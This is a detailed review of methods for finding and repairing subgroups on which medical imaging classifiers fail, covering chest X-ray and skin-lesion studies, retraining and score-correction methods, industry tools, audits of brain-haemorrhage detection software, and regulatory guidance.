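When Bissoto and colleagues matched their groups to the records, they kept an attribute only if the difference between the group and the other images was statistically significant and met a cut-off of 0.3 on Cohen's h, a standard measure of effect size. For example, 50% compared with 35% gives an h of about 0.3. Men make up 59% of the test images, so a group could be labeled "males" if about 73% of its images showed men.

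The view of the X-ray was the attribute most strongly linked to the groups. The beam usually passes from back to front (PA) in standing patients, but from front to back (AP) in patients in bed, which makes the heart look larger. Only three of the 12 recorded illnesses and findings were linked to any group. Seven of the 15 groups remained wholly or partly unexplained. For example, A4 and A14 have the same description in the records, but the model's sensitivity was 0.39 on one and 0.15 on the other.

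When a discovered group matches an X-ray view, the view may not explain the group. In *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, an analysis of 112,104 NIH X-rays, AP images had higher odds of several findings, including cardiomegaly, even after adjustment for age and sex. The researchers attribute this both to the imaging technique and to AP images being taken of sicker patients. Yu and colleagues also ran MCSD, their compactness method, on CheXpert. The images sampled from its error slice were all frontal for ill patients and all left-side views for healthy ones. Most CheXpert images are frontal, so the result for ill patients is weak evidence of a pattern. CheXpert records the view, so a developer could check both results without a discovery method.

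The descriptions also cause trouble when people act on them. Bissoto and colleagues point out that the model finds only 10% of the enlarged hearts in A0, the group linked to men with a high body mass index, and 17% in a BiomedCLIP group linked to older patients. They propose sending patients with these characteristics to a doctor for manual assessment. But their own table of recorded groups gives a sensitivity of 0.48 for all men, 0.47 for morbidly obese patients and 0.45 for patients over 60, against 0.47 overall. The rule for older patients would send more than half of all the images to a doctor, although the model does almost as well on them as on everyone else. (The table doesn't combine sex with body mass index, so obese men could still be a problem.)

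This repeats the zebra mistake with real patients. Flagging new patients by the cluster they fall into, which Bissoto and colleagues also propose, would be safer and requires no description. For A5, however, this would mostly flag patients the model classifies as positive.

#### The pacemaker repair

Bissoto and colleagues also tried to repair the model using A10. They noticed many pacemakers in the A10 images, so they suspected that the model relied on them. They retrained it with a method that minimises the error of the worst-performing group, using membership of A10 as the group label. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on pacemaker cases.

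The pacemaker labels cover only 200 test images. Even if all 200 showed a pacemaker and half of the patients had an enlarged heart, the standard error of each model's score would be about three points, as large as the improvement. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this suggests because both models were tested on the same images. The team describes the experiment as a proof of concept, and it shows that cluster membership can serve as a training label without anyone labelling pacemakers first.

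### Can an embedding hide the cause?

Halimi and colleagues at the company AZmed in Paris cluster a description of the image signal instead of an embedding. As mentioned in the first section, they object that training makes networks ignore technical differences between images.

An image can be broken down into wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine detail and noise (high frequencies). For each image, Halimi and colleagues compute how strong the waves are at each frequency, averaged over all directions. They compare these profiles by shape, ignoring overall height, so two images with the same balance of coarse and fine detail count as similar even if one is brighter.

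They trained classifiers on CheXpert for three conditions: atelectasis, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). They then pooled test images from four collections and clustered the images' profiles. The AUROC varied more between these clusters than between random groups matched in size and share of positive cases, sometimes nearly twice as much. The result held for two other network designs.

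The random groups are a valuable control that the study of enlarged hearts lacks, but they don't control for differences between hospitals. The atelectasis classifier had an AUROC of 0.89 on the Spanish collection and 0.74 on the Boston one. If each hospital's images have a typical frequency profile, as seems likely given their different machines and software, clusters that merely sorted the images by hospital would also differ in AUROC.

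A second experiment avoids this by clustering each outside collection separately. The researchers merged all clusters of fewer than ten images into one group of outliers. In seven of nine tests, the AUROC was lower on the outliers than on the whole collection, by up to 0.21. The average drop across all nine tests was 0.086, compared with 0.025 and 0.032 for two established detectors of unusual images. On new CheXpert images, the AUROC was not markedly lower on the outliers, which the researchers expected because the network had trained on that collection.

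The most striking figure is for pleural effusion in the NIH collection, where the worst slice had an AUROC of 0.645, while groups defined by age, sex and view scored between 0.824 and 0.863. The 0.645 equals the overall AUROC of 0.835 minus the drop of 0.190 for the outliers, so the slice is evidently the merged group of outliers. Its members' profiles may be unusual in different ways, and nobody could describe them as one kind of patient. AUROC is also noisy in small groups. In a group of 40 images, half of them positive, chance alone could move an AUROC of 0.84 by about 0.13 in either direction.

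Halimi and colleagues did not cluster embeddings of the same images, so their results don't show that slice discovery on embeddings would miss these failures. One of the two detectors they compared against uses the classifier's embedding, but it flags unusual images by distance and does not sort images into slices. Other evidence suggests that embeddings retain a lot of information about the machine. Zech and colleagues found that the hospital accounted for more of the variation in an embedding than pneumonia did. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tested 11 pretrained networks on images of blood cells and found that a simple classifier could identify which of four scanners had taken an image about 99% of the time, even among white blood cells of a single type. *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer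 Learning* (2026) found that searching for similar CT scans by their embeddings worked hardly better than chance. The paper suggests, without testing this directly, that scanner and protocol can outweigh the clinical findings.

These results don't fully answer the objection. A classifier trained on scanner labels can use a faint trace that clustering without labels would never separate, and an embedding can more easily retain a scanner's overall signature than the blur in one image. Most of the networks were also pretrained for general use, while the objection applies most directly to a model's own embedding, which training shapes for one diagnosis. A fair test would run embedding methods and frequency profiles on the same set of images whose failures have a known technical cause, such as blur.

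### Groups that have names from the start

*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids unexplained clusters by defining the groups in advance. Its method, CAPRA, is meant for hospitals where facts such as the patient's age or the view are missing from the records. CAPRA trains networks to predict these facts from the image, then corrects the predictions using a small set of images with real records. It gives each image a set of probabilities, such as a 70% chance of being an AP view, and developers can compare the model's performance across the predicted groups.

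The CheXpert test of CAPRA used a pleural effusion detector and four attributes: sex, age band, frontal or side view, and AP or PA. CAPRA's groups agreed with the real AP and PA labels for 70.5% of images. ExMap, an older method that clusters heatmaps of the image areas a model relies on, reached 84.2%. If the labels are as unbalanced as in the cardiomegaly test set, where 84% of the images labelled AP or PA were AP, always guessing "AP" would do about as well as ExMap and better than CAPRA. On a collection of eye photographs, CAPRA did much better than ExMap, with 83.3% agreement against 37.4%.

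Li and colleagues also gave CAPRA's groups to five existing methods for training more robust models. Accuracy on the worst group rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. The exception was the strongest method on CheXpert, which did better without CAPRA (77.7% against 74.5%). They suggest that CAPRA adds less when a method already captures the main groups.

Every CAPRA group has a meaning, but the method can find only failures along the attributes on its list. It would not have found the ECG cables unless somebody had already thought to label cables. Clustering could find them, but people had to look at the slices and recognise the cables.

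The CAPRA and cardiomegaly studies also judge their groups in opposite ways. Bissoto and colleagues prefer a larger performance gap between groups because it exposes more failure, while Li and colleagues prefer a smaller one. On CheXpert, Li and colleagues reported gaps of 6.3 points for groups based on the real records, 22.5 for CAPRA, 63.1 for ExMap and 81.3 for clusters of plain image features. Gap size can't show which method is better, because sorting by prediction is enough to produce a large gap. It is more useful to test whether a description drawn from a group also predicts errors on images that the method did not select. Drains pass this test, but nobody has yet tried it on ECG cables.

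## Does finding a slice help to fix it?

A developer who knows that a model fails on untreated patients can try to correct the model. Most correction methods need a group label on every training image, which a developer who had to search for the slice usually lacks. Several researchers have therefore used the output of a discovery method in place of these labels, as Bissoto and colleagues did in their small pacemaker test.

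### What each repair needs

The most direct fix is to collect more images of the kind the model often misclassifies. To find them, the developer needs either a description to search with or a program that picks suitable images from a larger pool. The new images need class labels, but nobody has to sort the existing training set into groups.

Reweighting keeps the same images but makes errors on the small group count for more. In the invented hospital, giving each of the 200 untreated patients a weight of four would match the total influence of the 800 treated ones. Resampling has a similar effect by showing the network the rare images more often. Both methods require a group label for each training image. Just Train Twice (JTT) avoids this requirement by giving extra weight to images the model got wrong early in training.

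GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) needs the same group labels but changes the goal of training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. GroupDRO minimises the average loss of the worst-off group:

minimise over models f: max over groups g of [ (1 / n_g) × sum of loss(f(x), y) over the images in g ]

Here n_g is the number of training images in group g. Suppose model A has an average loss of 0.2 on treated patients and 1.0 on untreated ones, while model B has 0.4 and 0.5. If 80% of patients are treated, the average loss over all patients is 0.36 for A and 0.42 for B, so A is better under the ordinary training objective. B is better under GroupDRO because its worst-group loss is 0.5, compared with 1.0 for A.

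Reweighting and GroupDRO can do little for a network that fits its training images perfectly, because its loss is then close to zero in every group. A strong penalty on large network weights prevents this. Sohoni and colleagues set the penalty to 1 for GroupDRO on the Waterbirds photographs, compared with 0.0001 for ordinary training.

Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting (DFR), keeps the network's embedding and refits only the final layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group. Only that set needs group labels. The method assumes that the embedding already contains signs of the disease and that the final layer gives the spurious cue too much weight.

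### Clusters in place of true groups

After GEORGE clusters each class, it trains a new network with GroupDRO, using the clusters as the groups. Sohoni and colleagues tested this in 2020 on four datasets whose true groups they knew but hid from the method. The first was Waterbirds. In the second, the network had to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five, after the researchers had removed 95% of the 8s. In the third, it had to tell whether a celebrity was blond, and only 6% of the blond faces were men. The fourth was ISIC, a public collection of skin lesion images to classify as benign or malignant.

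The table gives performance on the worst group, with overall performance in brackets. The figures are accuracies in per cent, except for ISIC, where they are AUROCs.

| Task | Ordinary training | GEORGE | GroupDRO with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3 (97.3) | 76.2 (95.7) | about 90 |
| Digits | 93.9 (98.7) | 95.7 (98.1) | 96.8 (98.0) |
| Blond hair | 40.3 (95.7) | 53.7 (94.6) | 89.3 (92.8) |
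| ISIC, lesions without a coloured patch | 0.922 (0.957) | 0.912 (0.927) | 0.923 (0.933) |
| ISIC, lesions that needed a biopsy | 0.875 (0.957) | 0.876 (0.927) | 0.875 (0.933) |

The Waterbirds figure for true groups is calculated from the researchers' statement that true labels cut worst-group error by an average of 51% across the four datasets.

GEORGE achieved about half of the possible gain on Waterbirds, three fifths on the digits and a quarter on blond hair. As controls, the researchers also ran GroupDRO with random groups and with the two classes as groups. On blond hair, GEORGE did poorly even compared with these controls, so its 13-point gain there may have little to do with the clusters.

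The clusters were far from pure. Waterbirds on land made up 5% of their class and about 19% of the cluster that matched them best, while blond men made up 6% of their class and 14% of their best cluster. Clustering the embeddings of BiT, a large pretrained image network, gave a cluster that was 93% blond men. Worst-group accuracy then rose to 87.3%, almost as high as with true labels, but overall accuracy fell to 91.5%. BiT did worse than the model's own embedding on the other three collections, and choosing by silhouette score would have ruled it out even for blond hair. A developer without true labels could not have known that BiT was the right choice there.

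The paper's abstract reports gains of "up to 22 percentage points", compared with 13 for Waterbirds in the table. The larger figure comes from changing the validation set, the images developers use to choose the best version of a network during training. When the rare birds counted for more in validation than in training, GEORGE reached 83.3% and ordinary training 60.7%. With true group labels on the validation images alone, GEORGE reached 83.8%, so labelling a small validation set raised its Waterbirds score by almost eight points over the result in the table.

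Judging the repair by the clusters can also mislead. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst cluster rose only from 76.8% to 78.3%, while accuracy on the worst true group rose by 13 points. A developer who saw only the clusters would have overrated the original model and thought the repair had barely worked.

GEORGE lowered overall accuracy by 0.6 to 1.6 points on the three tasks scored by accuracy. It took two to three times as long as ordinary training because it trains two networks. Training the second network for less time cut the total to 1.3 times that of ordinary training and kept more than 70% of the worst-group gain on Waterbirds and the blond-hair task.

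### A slice that retraining did not fix

Discovery worked on the skin lesions, the only medical data in this experiment, but the repair failed. Brightly coloured patches appear in 48% of the benign images and make those images easy to classify. GEORGE separated the lesions without a patch almost perfectly. In 70% of runs it also separated out the benign lesions that doctors could diagnose only with a biopsy, a group the researchers had not defined in advance.

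Retraining on these clusters did not improve the AUROC on either group, and the overall AUROC fell by three points. Using the true labels did not help either. GroupDRO with true labels could not significantly lower the loss on lesions without a patch, even on the training images, so Sohoni and colleagues suspect that these lesions are inherently harder to classify or that the network is too small.

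The clusters were still useful for choosing a threshold. If a clinic set the threshold by overall specificity, it would get more false alarms than expected among lesions without a patch, because the easy images raise the average. It could set a separate threshold for that group without retraining. (The paper describes the shortfall as one of sensitivity, but the groups divide only the benign images.)

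Retraining may also not help when images are mislabelled. GroupDRO concentrates on the group with the highest loss, and that group may have wrong labels. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled some images, GEORGE still helped on the digits and skin lesions, but only while each class had fewer wrong labels than the smallest real group had images. They also had to discard small clusters, which may be the slices a developer wants to find. Wang and colleagues found a slice of news articles on which the labels, not the model, seemed to be wrong. A developer should therefore look at some of a slice's examples before training harder on them.

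### Adding images along the failure direction

In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022), Jain and colleagues used their boundary between right and wrong answers to choose new training images. In each of the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, they reduced the number of training images from one category, such as beavers among the aquatic mammals. They then scored a pool of unused images and added those farthest on the wrong-answer side of the boundary. Accuracy on the reduced categories rose more than when they added random images or those on which the model was least confident, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. This method doesn't need a description of the slice, but the pool must have class labels and contain the underrepresented kind of image.

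The researchers also tried generated images. A network trained on a fifth of CIFAR-10 did badly on some kinds of image, such as white cats on grass. For each of the ten classes, they used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make 100 pictures from a description of the failure. They added these to the training data and retrained only the last layer. Accuracy on real photographs matching the descriptions rose more than it did with the same number of pictures generated from generic prompts, such as "a photo of a cat".

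The generic pictures are a good control because they rule out a benefit from extra data alone. But the researchers had deliberately weakened the network, and they used CLIP both to find the failure and to select the test photographs that matched it. A general image generator may also be unable to produce a convincing collapsed lung, so hospitals would find it easier to add real images from an unused pool.

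Jain and colleagues found a possible target for repair in the NIH chest X-rays. Among patients without fluid around the lung, front-to-back images made up 38% of the images but 55% of the errors. The overall error rate was 12.6%, so the model was wrong on about 18% of these images and 9% of the others. Their main repair experiments used only the small photographs.

### Changing the training examples behind a slice

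InfEmbed can trace a slice to the training examples that harmed the model's performance on it, so one possible fix is to remove or correct those examples. Wang and colleagues tested this tracing on bone-age X-rays. They added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image from the mid-puberty group and left the test images unchanged. In all three cases, the worst slice consisted mostly of mid-puberty test images, and around 80% of the most harmful training examples had the added mark.

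The researchers did not report removing these examples and retraining the model, so there is no measured gain. Removal would also have been the wrong repair, because every mid-puberty training image carried the mark, and deleting them all would have left the network with no examples of that age group. A developer would have to erase the mark or collect clean images. Deletion is more plausible when a cue appears in only part of a class, but it still shrinks the training set.

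### Repairs that start from a named attribute

*LADDER* (2024) combines discovery and repair. It retrieves sentences that describe attributes linked to the errors, such as the presence of a chest tube, then uses the similarity between images and text to label each image as having the attribute or not. The repair uses these automatic labels instead of human group labels. According to *CASPER* (2026), a paper on testing software built on language models, the LADDER researchers tried both reweighting and fine-tuning on balanced data, and fine-tuning worked better. Both repairs depend on the automatic labels being right, which is difficult for something as faint as a drain on an X-ray.

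CAPRA raised worst-group accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons, but balanced accuracy in only 11. The largest gains came with GroupDRO, whose balanced accuracy on skin lesions was 33.8% without CAPRA. Li and colleagues say that the version of GroupDRO they used is poorly suited to missing metadata, so these gains partly reflect a weak starting point.

The best worst-group result on eye photographs was 79.0% with CAPRA and 66.9% without it. On skin lesions, it was 49.4% with CAPRA and 39.1% without. The exception mentioned earlier was last-layer retraining on chest X-rays, where adding CAPRA also lowered balanced accuracy by 8.5 points. These comparisons don't include GroupDRO with true groups, so they can't show how much of the possible gain CAPRA achieved.

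### Correcting the scores instead of the network

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, from September 2026, corrects a model's scores for a known cue, the chest drain, without retraining the network. Mohamed Amine Kina and Eike Petersen argue that ordinary training teaches a model how common the disease is among patients with and without drains. The model then scores patients with a drain too high and those without one too low.

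The correction converts each score r from the disease rate p in the patient's own group to a reference rate q that is the same for everyone:

new score = a / (a + b), where a = r × q / p and b = (1 − r) × (1 − q) / (1 − p)

Suppose that 75% of patients with a drain and 25% of patients without one have a collapsed lung, and that q is 50%. A patient with a drain and a score of 0.75 gets a new score of 0.5. A patient without a drain and a score of 0.5 gets a new score of 0.75, and so now ranks above the first patient. In practice, the researchers fit a separate correction curve for each group on validation images, weighting sick and healthy patients equally.

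They tested the models on two kinds of patients. In the "aligned" test, the sick patients had drains and the healthy ones did not. In the "misaligned" test, it was the other way round. These are the AUROCs before and after the correction:

| Network and data | Aligned, before | Misaligned, before | Aligned, after | Misaligned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CheXpert | 0.995 | 0.226 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
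| DenseNet-121, SIIM-ACR | 0.991 | 0.496 | 0.893 | 0.731 |
| MedSigLIP, CheXpert | 0.893 | 0.568 | 0.757 | 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight, CheXpert | 0.898 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.893 |

SIIM-ACR is another public collection of chest X-rays. MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight are large pretrained medical networks. The researchers left them unchanged and trained a small classifier on top.

An AUROC of 0.226 is much worse than guessing, so the first network ranked patients mostly by their drains. The correction removed that effect and did better on misaligned patients than last-layer retraining, which reached 0.806 on aligned and 0.452 on misaligned patients. The correction also lowered AUROC on aligned patients from 0.995 to 0.73. Much of the lost performance came from recognising drains, which is of little use to a doctor, but a hospital that looked only at an average score would see a worse model.

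The gain is also limited because a rising correction curve does not change the order of patients within each group. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, the AUROC would therefore stay the same. The correction would raise these patients' scores, so a fixed threshold would catch more collapsed lungs but also produce more false alarms.

The method can only be used if it is known at prediction time whether the patient has a drain. For CheXpert, this information came from a drain detector with an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 images, and only images with very high or very low detector scores were kept. Ordinary patients would include many unclear cases. Each test set had only 100 images, 25 for each combination of disease and drain, so an AUROC of 0.73 has a standard error of about 0.07. The jump from 0.226 is far too large to be chance, but the smaller differences between competing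 repairs are uncertain.

### When one shortcut replaces another

The repair went too far in the two pretrained medical networks. After the correction, both did clearly better on misaligned patients than on aligned ones. The original bias had reversed, so a drain now seemed to lower the predicted chance of a collapsed lung.

A repair can also make a model rely less on one cue and more on another, a problem often compared to Whac-A-Mole. Suppose 100 patients have a collapsed lung. Of the 80 with a drain, 40 also have ECG cables. Of the 20 without a drain, 18 have cables because they are being monitored in the emergency department. Among healthy patients, 20% have cables whether or not they have a drain.

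At first, 58% of the sick patients have cables. A developer who wants to stop the model from relying on drains gives each of the 20 untreated patients a weight of four, and balances the healthy patients in the same way. The drain then no longer predicts the disease, but the weighted share of sick patients with cables is now

(40 + 4 × 18) / (80 + 4 × 20) = 70%

The share among healthy patients is still 20%. A program that detected only cables would have had an AUROC of 0.69 before the repair and 0.75 after it, so removing the drain made the cable a better shortcut.

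One defence is to balance all the cues at once, but the groups soon become tiny. In this example, only two of the 100 sick patients have neither a drain nor cables, and a network could memorise them. Li and colleagues make the same point about combinations of recorded attributes, so CAPRA measures the risk for each attribute separately. GEORGE treats every cluster as a group, so it can protect against several failures, but only those that its clusters separate. Jain and colleagues' method finds only one direction per class, so it could easily miss the second cue.

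All these defences require someone to have already found the second cue. A developer can run slice discovery again on the repaired model and compare the new error slices with the old ones. The drain study scored its repaired models only on drains, so its results can't show whether the models came to rely more on cables or anything else.

### Gains at a new hospital

None of these experiments shows that a repair based on discovered groups improves performance on the worst group at a new hospital. Sohoni and colleagues tested on a random tenth of the skin-lesion collection that supplied their training images. The drain study used two X-ray collections but trained and tested models separately on each.

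Li and colleagues came closest, with an external test on handheld-camera eye photographs that they had not used for training or tuning. They say that CAPRA's groups remained informative there. However, they scored that test with balanced accuracy and macro-F1, which average over the grades of disease and don't measure performance on the worst group of patients.

The effect of a repair could easily differ between hospitals, because the correction curves and group weights depend on the share of patients with drains, which varies. To test this, researchers could repair a model with one hospital's images, then label the same slice at another hospital and compare the original and repaired models on it.

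## What companies and regulators report from real use

The repair experiments used public datasets and research models. Companies that sell or run models have stronger reasons than researchers to find failing groups, and far more data to search, but they publish little about how they do it. Apple has published the most detailed account, which covers text rather than images. Hospitals have published more than vendors, mostly audits of commercial software that detects brain bleeds. In nearly all these accounts, people defined the failing groups by hand or took them from the records.

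### Slices that engineers define

Google's TensorFlow Model Analysis is a free library that computes a model's scores separately for each slice the developer names, such as each country in the records. Microsoft's Error Analysis toolkit searches for slices by fitting a decision tree that uses recorded features to separate errors from correct predictions. Both rely on recorded features rather than clusters of embeddings. Google researchers also helped develop Slice Finder, the search over recorded attributes described earlier. Public accounts of what any of these tools found in a live product are scarce.

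*Overton* (Ré, Niu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that Apple had used for over a year to build and monitor products, including one that answers factual questions. (Christopher Ré also worked on the hidden stratification study.) The paper reports that a product commonly has hundreds of subsets to watch. One subset might make up only 0.1% of queries but matter a great deal because the company advertises the feature it covers. Getting all of those queries wrong would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, and a random test set of 10,000 queries would contain only about ten of them. Apple's annotators and engineers therefore maintain curated test sets.

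An engineer defines a slice by tagging examples, such as queries about nutrition. Overton reports accuracy on that slice and gives the model extra capacity to learn the task on those examples alone. Because the tags are imperfect, the model also learns to recognise whether a new query belongs to the slice. It then combines the predictions from overlapping slices into one answer. In Snorkel, an open-source project whose ideas Overton uses, developers define slices with short programs called slicing functions.

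One Apple product gained more than 50 points of F1 on a slice of rare, difficult queries without any new training data. In these queries, the system had to work out which person, place or thing a name referred to. Ré and colleagues don't give the starting score or the size of the slice, and they published only relative figures because the products are commercially sensitive.

Across four products, Overton made 40% to 82% fewer errors than the systems it replaced. The Overton paper's abstract gives this as a 1.7- to 2.9-fold reduction, but an 82% reduction is 5.6-fold. Overton replaced each old system completely, including its training labels and network design, so we can't tell from these figures how much the slices contributed. *Declarative Machine Learning Systems* (2021) repeats the 40% to 82% range without measuring it again, and adds that Apple needed a much smaller engineering team.

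Engineers found the slices by examining the product's logs, with the help of tools outside Overton. Some of those tools may have used embeddings, but the paper describes people choosing the slices. Overton is therefore good evidence that a large company found tracking slices worthwhile, but not that an algorithm can discover them.

### Driving data and embedding viewers

Driving companies collect far more video than they can label, so they need ways to pick out the difficult scenes. In a 2021 talk, Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, said the company's engineers had written more than 200 triggers, rules that make cars send back a clip when, for example, the radar and the cameras disagree. These rules can catch previously unseen failures, but only those that set off an existing trigger.

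Scale AI launched Nucleus, a tool for searching images by metadata, automatically generated tags or visual similarity. Its launch post says one customer's vehicle detector did poorly in certain environments because the training images mostly showed vehicles near the bottom of the picture, so the model had learned to associate that position with cars. Such a shortcut is plausible, but the post is marketing and doesn't say how the customer found it.

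Just over a year later, Scale AI said that Nucleus had helped more than 100 organisations explore their data and debug their models, but it published no figures on what they found. Users can also upload their own embeddings, so a team could search with those from its own model or an outside network. In June 2026, Scale AI's *Getting Started* page still described Nucleus as a tool for debugging models. Voxel51's free tool, FiftyOne, also plots a dataset's embeddings so that users can select a group of points and look at the images. With both products, the user does most of the discovery.

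Aquarium Learning sold a similar service to computer vision companies and then changed direction. In its *Tidepool* announcement, the company says its embedding technology would also suit makers of chatbots and other text products. Tidepool clustered what users typed, had a language model summarise each cluster and tracked whether a topic went with good or bad outcomes. This is close to slice discovery, but the company sold it as a way to learn what customers wanted. According to the *Aquarium* page of its investor Sequoia Capital, the company started in 2020, was acquired in 2024 and is now part of Notion. The page gives no reason for the sale, so it doesn't show whether demand for finding model errors was weak.

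*VISLIX*, the tool that six engineers tried for half an hour each, is the closest a driving supplier has come to publishing embedding-based slice discovery. Researchers at Bosch and two universities designed it after consulting two industry experts on autonomous driving and driver assistance. It uses an outside network to embed each missed object or false alarm and the image area around it, then clusters these errors. It is a research prototype, and nothing in the paper suggests that Bosch used it to approve a detector for sale.

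The prototype can also understate a slice's recall. It counts a correct detection as part of the slice only if the detection is closer to the nearest error than neighbouring errors are to each other on average. If the correct detections were scattered evenly among the errors, this rule would leave out roughly half of them. For example, a slice with 20 missed cars and 80 detected ones has a recall of 80%, but the prototype would count only about 40 of the detected cars and report 40 / 60 = 67%. Engineers could then spend time on slices that are no worse than average.

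### Commercial detectors of brain haemorrhage

Several companies sell software that checks head CT scans for bleeding and alerts the radiologist. Hospitals use these products on many patients, and radiologists read every scan anyway, so researchers can easily compare the software's results with the radiologists' readings. The audits below report results for separate groups of patients.

| Study | Product | Sensitivity, all bleeds | Weak group | Sensitivity in that group |
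|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedrini and colleagues | Aidoc | 84.0% | Subdural bleeds | 58.5% |
| *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software* | Aidoc | 85.7% | Outpatients | 53.8% |
| *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* | Viz.ai | 85.3% | Bleeds into the brain's fluid-filled chambers | 44% |

Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026, *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*) ran the AI tool Aidoc on 2,153 emergency scans in Geneva without showing radiologists its results. They sorted the 331 scans with a bleed by type and location. Subdural bleeds, which lie between the brain and its tough outer covering, made up 20% of the cases but about half of Aidoc's misses (27 of 53). Trainee radiologists found 95.4% of the same subdural bleeds, so most were visible on the scans. However, both Aidoc and the trainees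 were scored against the judgement of senior radiologists who were checking the trainees' reports, which probably favoured the trainees.

#### Where the software failed

The missed acute subdural bleeds were mostly 2 to 5 millimetres thick and lay along the falx or the tentorium, two folds of membrane that separate parts of the brain. Thickening of these membranes caused 35 of the software's 101 false alarms. The software therefore confused thin bleeds and thickened membranes with each other. Lowering its threshold would catch more of the bleeds but probably add false alarms in the same places.

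The number of bleeds in a scan also mattered. Sensitivity was 69.2% when there was bleeding at one site and 95.2% when there were several. Pedrini and colleagues point out that the software needs to find only one of several bleeds to flag the scan. If it found each bleed 69.2% of the time independently, it would flag

two bleeds: 1 − 0.308² = 91% of scans

three bleeds: 1 − 0.308³ = 97% of scans

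The 95.2% sensitivity fits this explanation, and 44 of the 53 misses were scans with a single bleeding site. Overall sensitivity therefore depends on the mix of patients, as in the first section's hypothetical hospital. At Geneva, 57% of the patients with a bleed had several sites. At a hospital where only 20% did, the same software would have a sensitivity of about 74%. Pedrini and colleagues list six evaluations of Aidoc, including their own, with sensitivities from 68.2% to 92.3%. Differences in patients may explain part of that range.

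#### Audits at other hospitals

*Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software* grouped 1,446 scans at a trauma centre by where the patient was. Aidoc's software detected 90.1% of the bleeds in inpatients, 82.1% in emergency patients and 53.8% in outpatients. The outpatient figure is based on 7 of 13 bleeds, with a confidence interval from 25% to 81%, so it is a reason to collect more outpatient scans but does not yet establish an error slice. *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* tested Viz.ai's software on 4,203 scans, then compared types of bleed in a random subset. In that subset, sensitivity ranged from 94% for bleeds within the brain tissue to 44% for bleeds into the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled chambers.

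*A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) studied qER, which a British company routinely used when reading hospital scans remotely. Thirty radiologists reviewed 1,315 scans from 44 hospitals and recorded a probable reason for each of the software's errors. Of the 16 missed bleeds, nine were subarachnoid (in the space around the brain), and the radiologists described eight of those as small or tiny. They judged none of the 16 significant. The most common reasons they gave for the 69 false alarms were patient movement (21), tumours (15) and calcified structures (14). Four of the seven researchers worked for the software's maker, Qure.ai.

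The audit identified causes of the errors but not the error rate for each cause. The software raised a false alarm on 5.7% of the 1,203 scans without a bleed. If movement had blurred 366 of those scans, 21 false alarms among them would match the average rate, and movement would not define an error slice. It probably blurred far fewer, and Qure.ai already warns users about such scans, but the audit didn't count them. The same kind of missing count misled readers of the zebra slices. To calculate the error rate for blurred scans, the radiologists would have had to mark movement on the correctly cleared scans as well.

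*Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* lists causes of false alarms for a product tested on injured patients. Calcification caused 16 of the 46. The paper also compares the original radiology reports with an expert's judgement. The reports were wrong in three cases, all of which the software got right. An audit that treated the reports as correct would have counted these cases as software errors, and a discovery method might have returned them as part of a slice.

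#### After someone finds the weak group

*Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* compares two versions of a haemorrhage detector on the same 996 scans. The later version found 91 of 103 bleeds, against 80 for the earlier one, and improved notably on subdural bleeds. But false alarms doubled from 22 to 44, so some of the gain may come from a lower threshold rather than a better ability to tell bleeds from other bright structures. Comparing the two versions at the same specificity would test this.

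In 2022, Oakden-Rayner and other researchers published an audit of the Adelaide hip-fracture network, conducted before any clinical use, that combined a test at another hospital with a review of the errors. The network made more errors in patients with abnormal bones, such as those deformed by Paget's disease. The chosen threshold also no longer gave the expected balance of sensitivity and specificity at the other hospital. A slice discovery algorithm would need enough patients with Paget's disease to form a cluster, whereas a radiologist can recognize the disease on sight.

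These audits took their groups from diagnoses, patient locations and radiologists' reviews of the errors, not from clustering embeddings. Those sources worked well because doctors already divide brain bleeds into types that differ in size, position and brightness. It is unknown whether clustering would have found anything more, since nobody has run it on the same scans.

### What regulators ask for

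The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 1,247 AI-assisted medical devices by May 2025, 523 of them in the preceding 24 months, according to Bissoto and colleagues. They cite a review in which fewer than 4% of these devices' public documents gave information on race or ethnicity, fewer than 1% on socioeconomic factors, and fewer than 19% on age subgroups. These figures may overstate how often manufacturers report subgroup results, because a document can state the race of the test patients without reporting results for each race. However, a manufacturer may have given the FDA subgroup results that the public summary leaves out.

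In nonbinding draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that manufacturers report performance by subgroups such as sex, age, race and disease severity, and encourages them to plan how they will monitor a device after sale. The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They will require developers to examine their data for possible biases and, where appropriate, to include performance on specific groups of people in the instructions for use. Neither text requires an algorithm that searches for unknown groups. Bissoto and colleagues say that nobody has yet systematically applied such algorithms to monitor medical devices.

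Subgroup results by age and sex can look good even when a product has a serious weakness. At Geneva, Aidoc's sensitivity was 82.0% for women and 86.7% for men, and ranged from 78.9% to 88.2% across three age groups. None of these differences was statistically significant. Across types of bleed, however, sensitivity ranged from 58.5% to 97.7%. A manufacturer could report results for every demographic group and still not mention subdural bleeds. The FDA's inclusion of disease severity helps, but a bleed's position along a membrane is not a grade of severity.

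Pettet and colleagues also found no link between errors and age or sex, but their test was weak. The confidence interval for the effect of sex ran from 0.36 to 7.03, where 1 means no difference in the odds of an error. So an audit can satisfy a request for demographic checks even if its sample is too small to detect a large gap.

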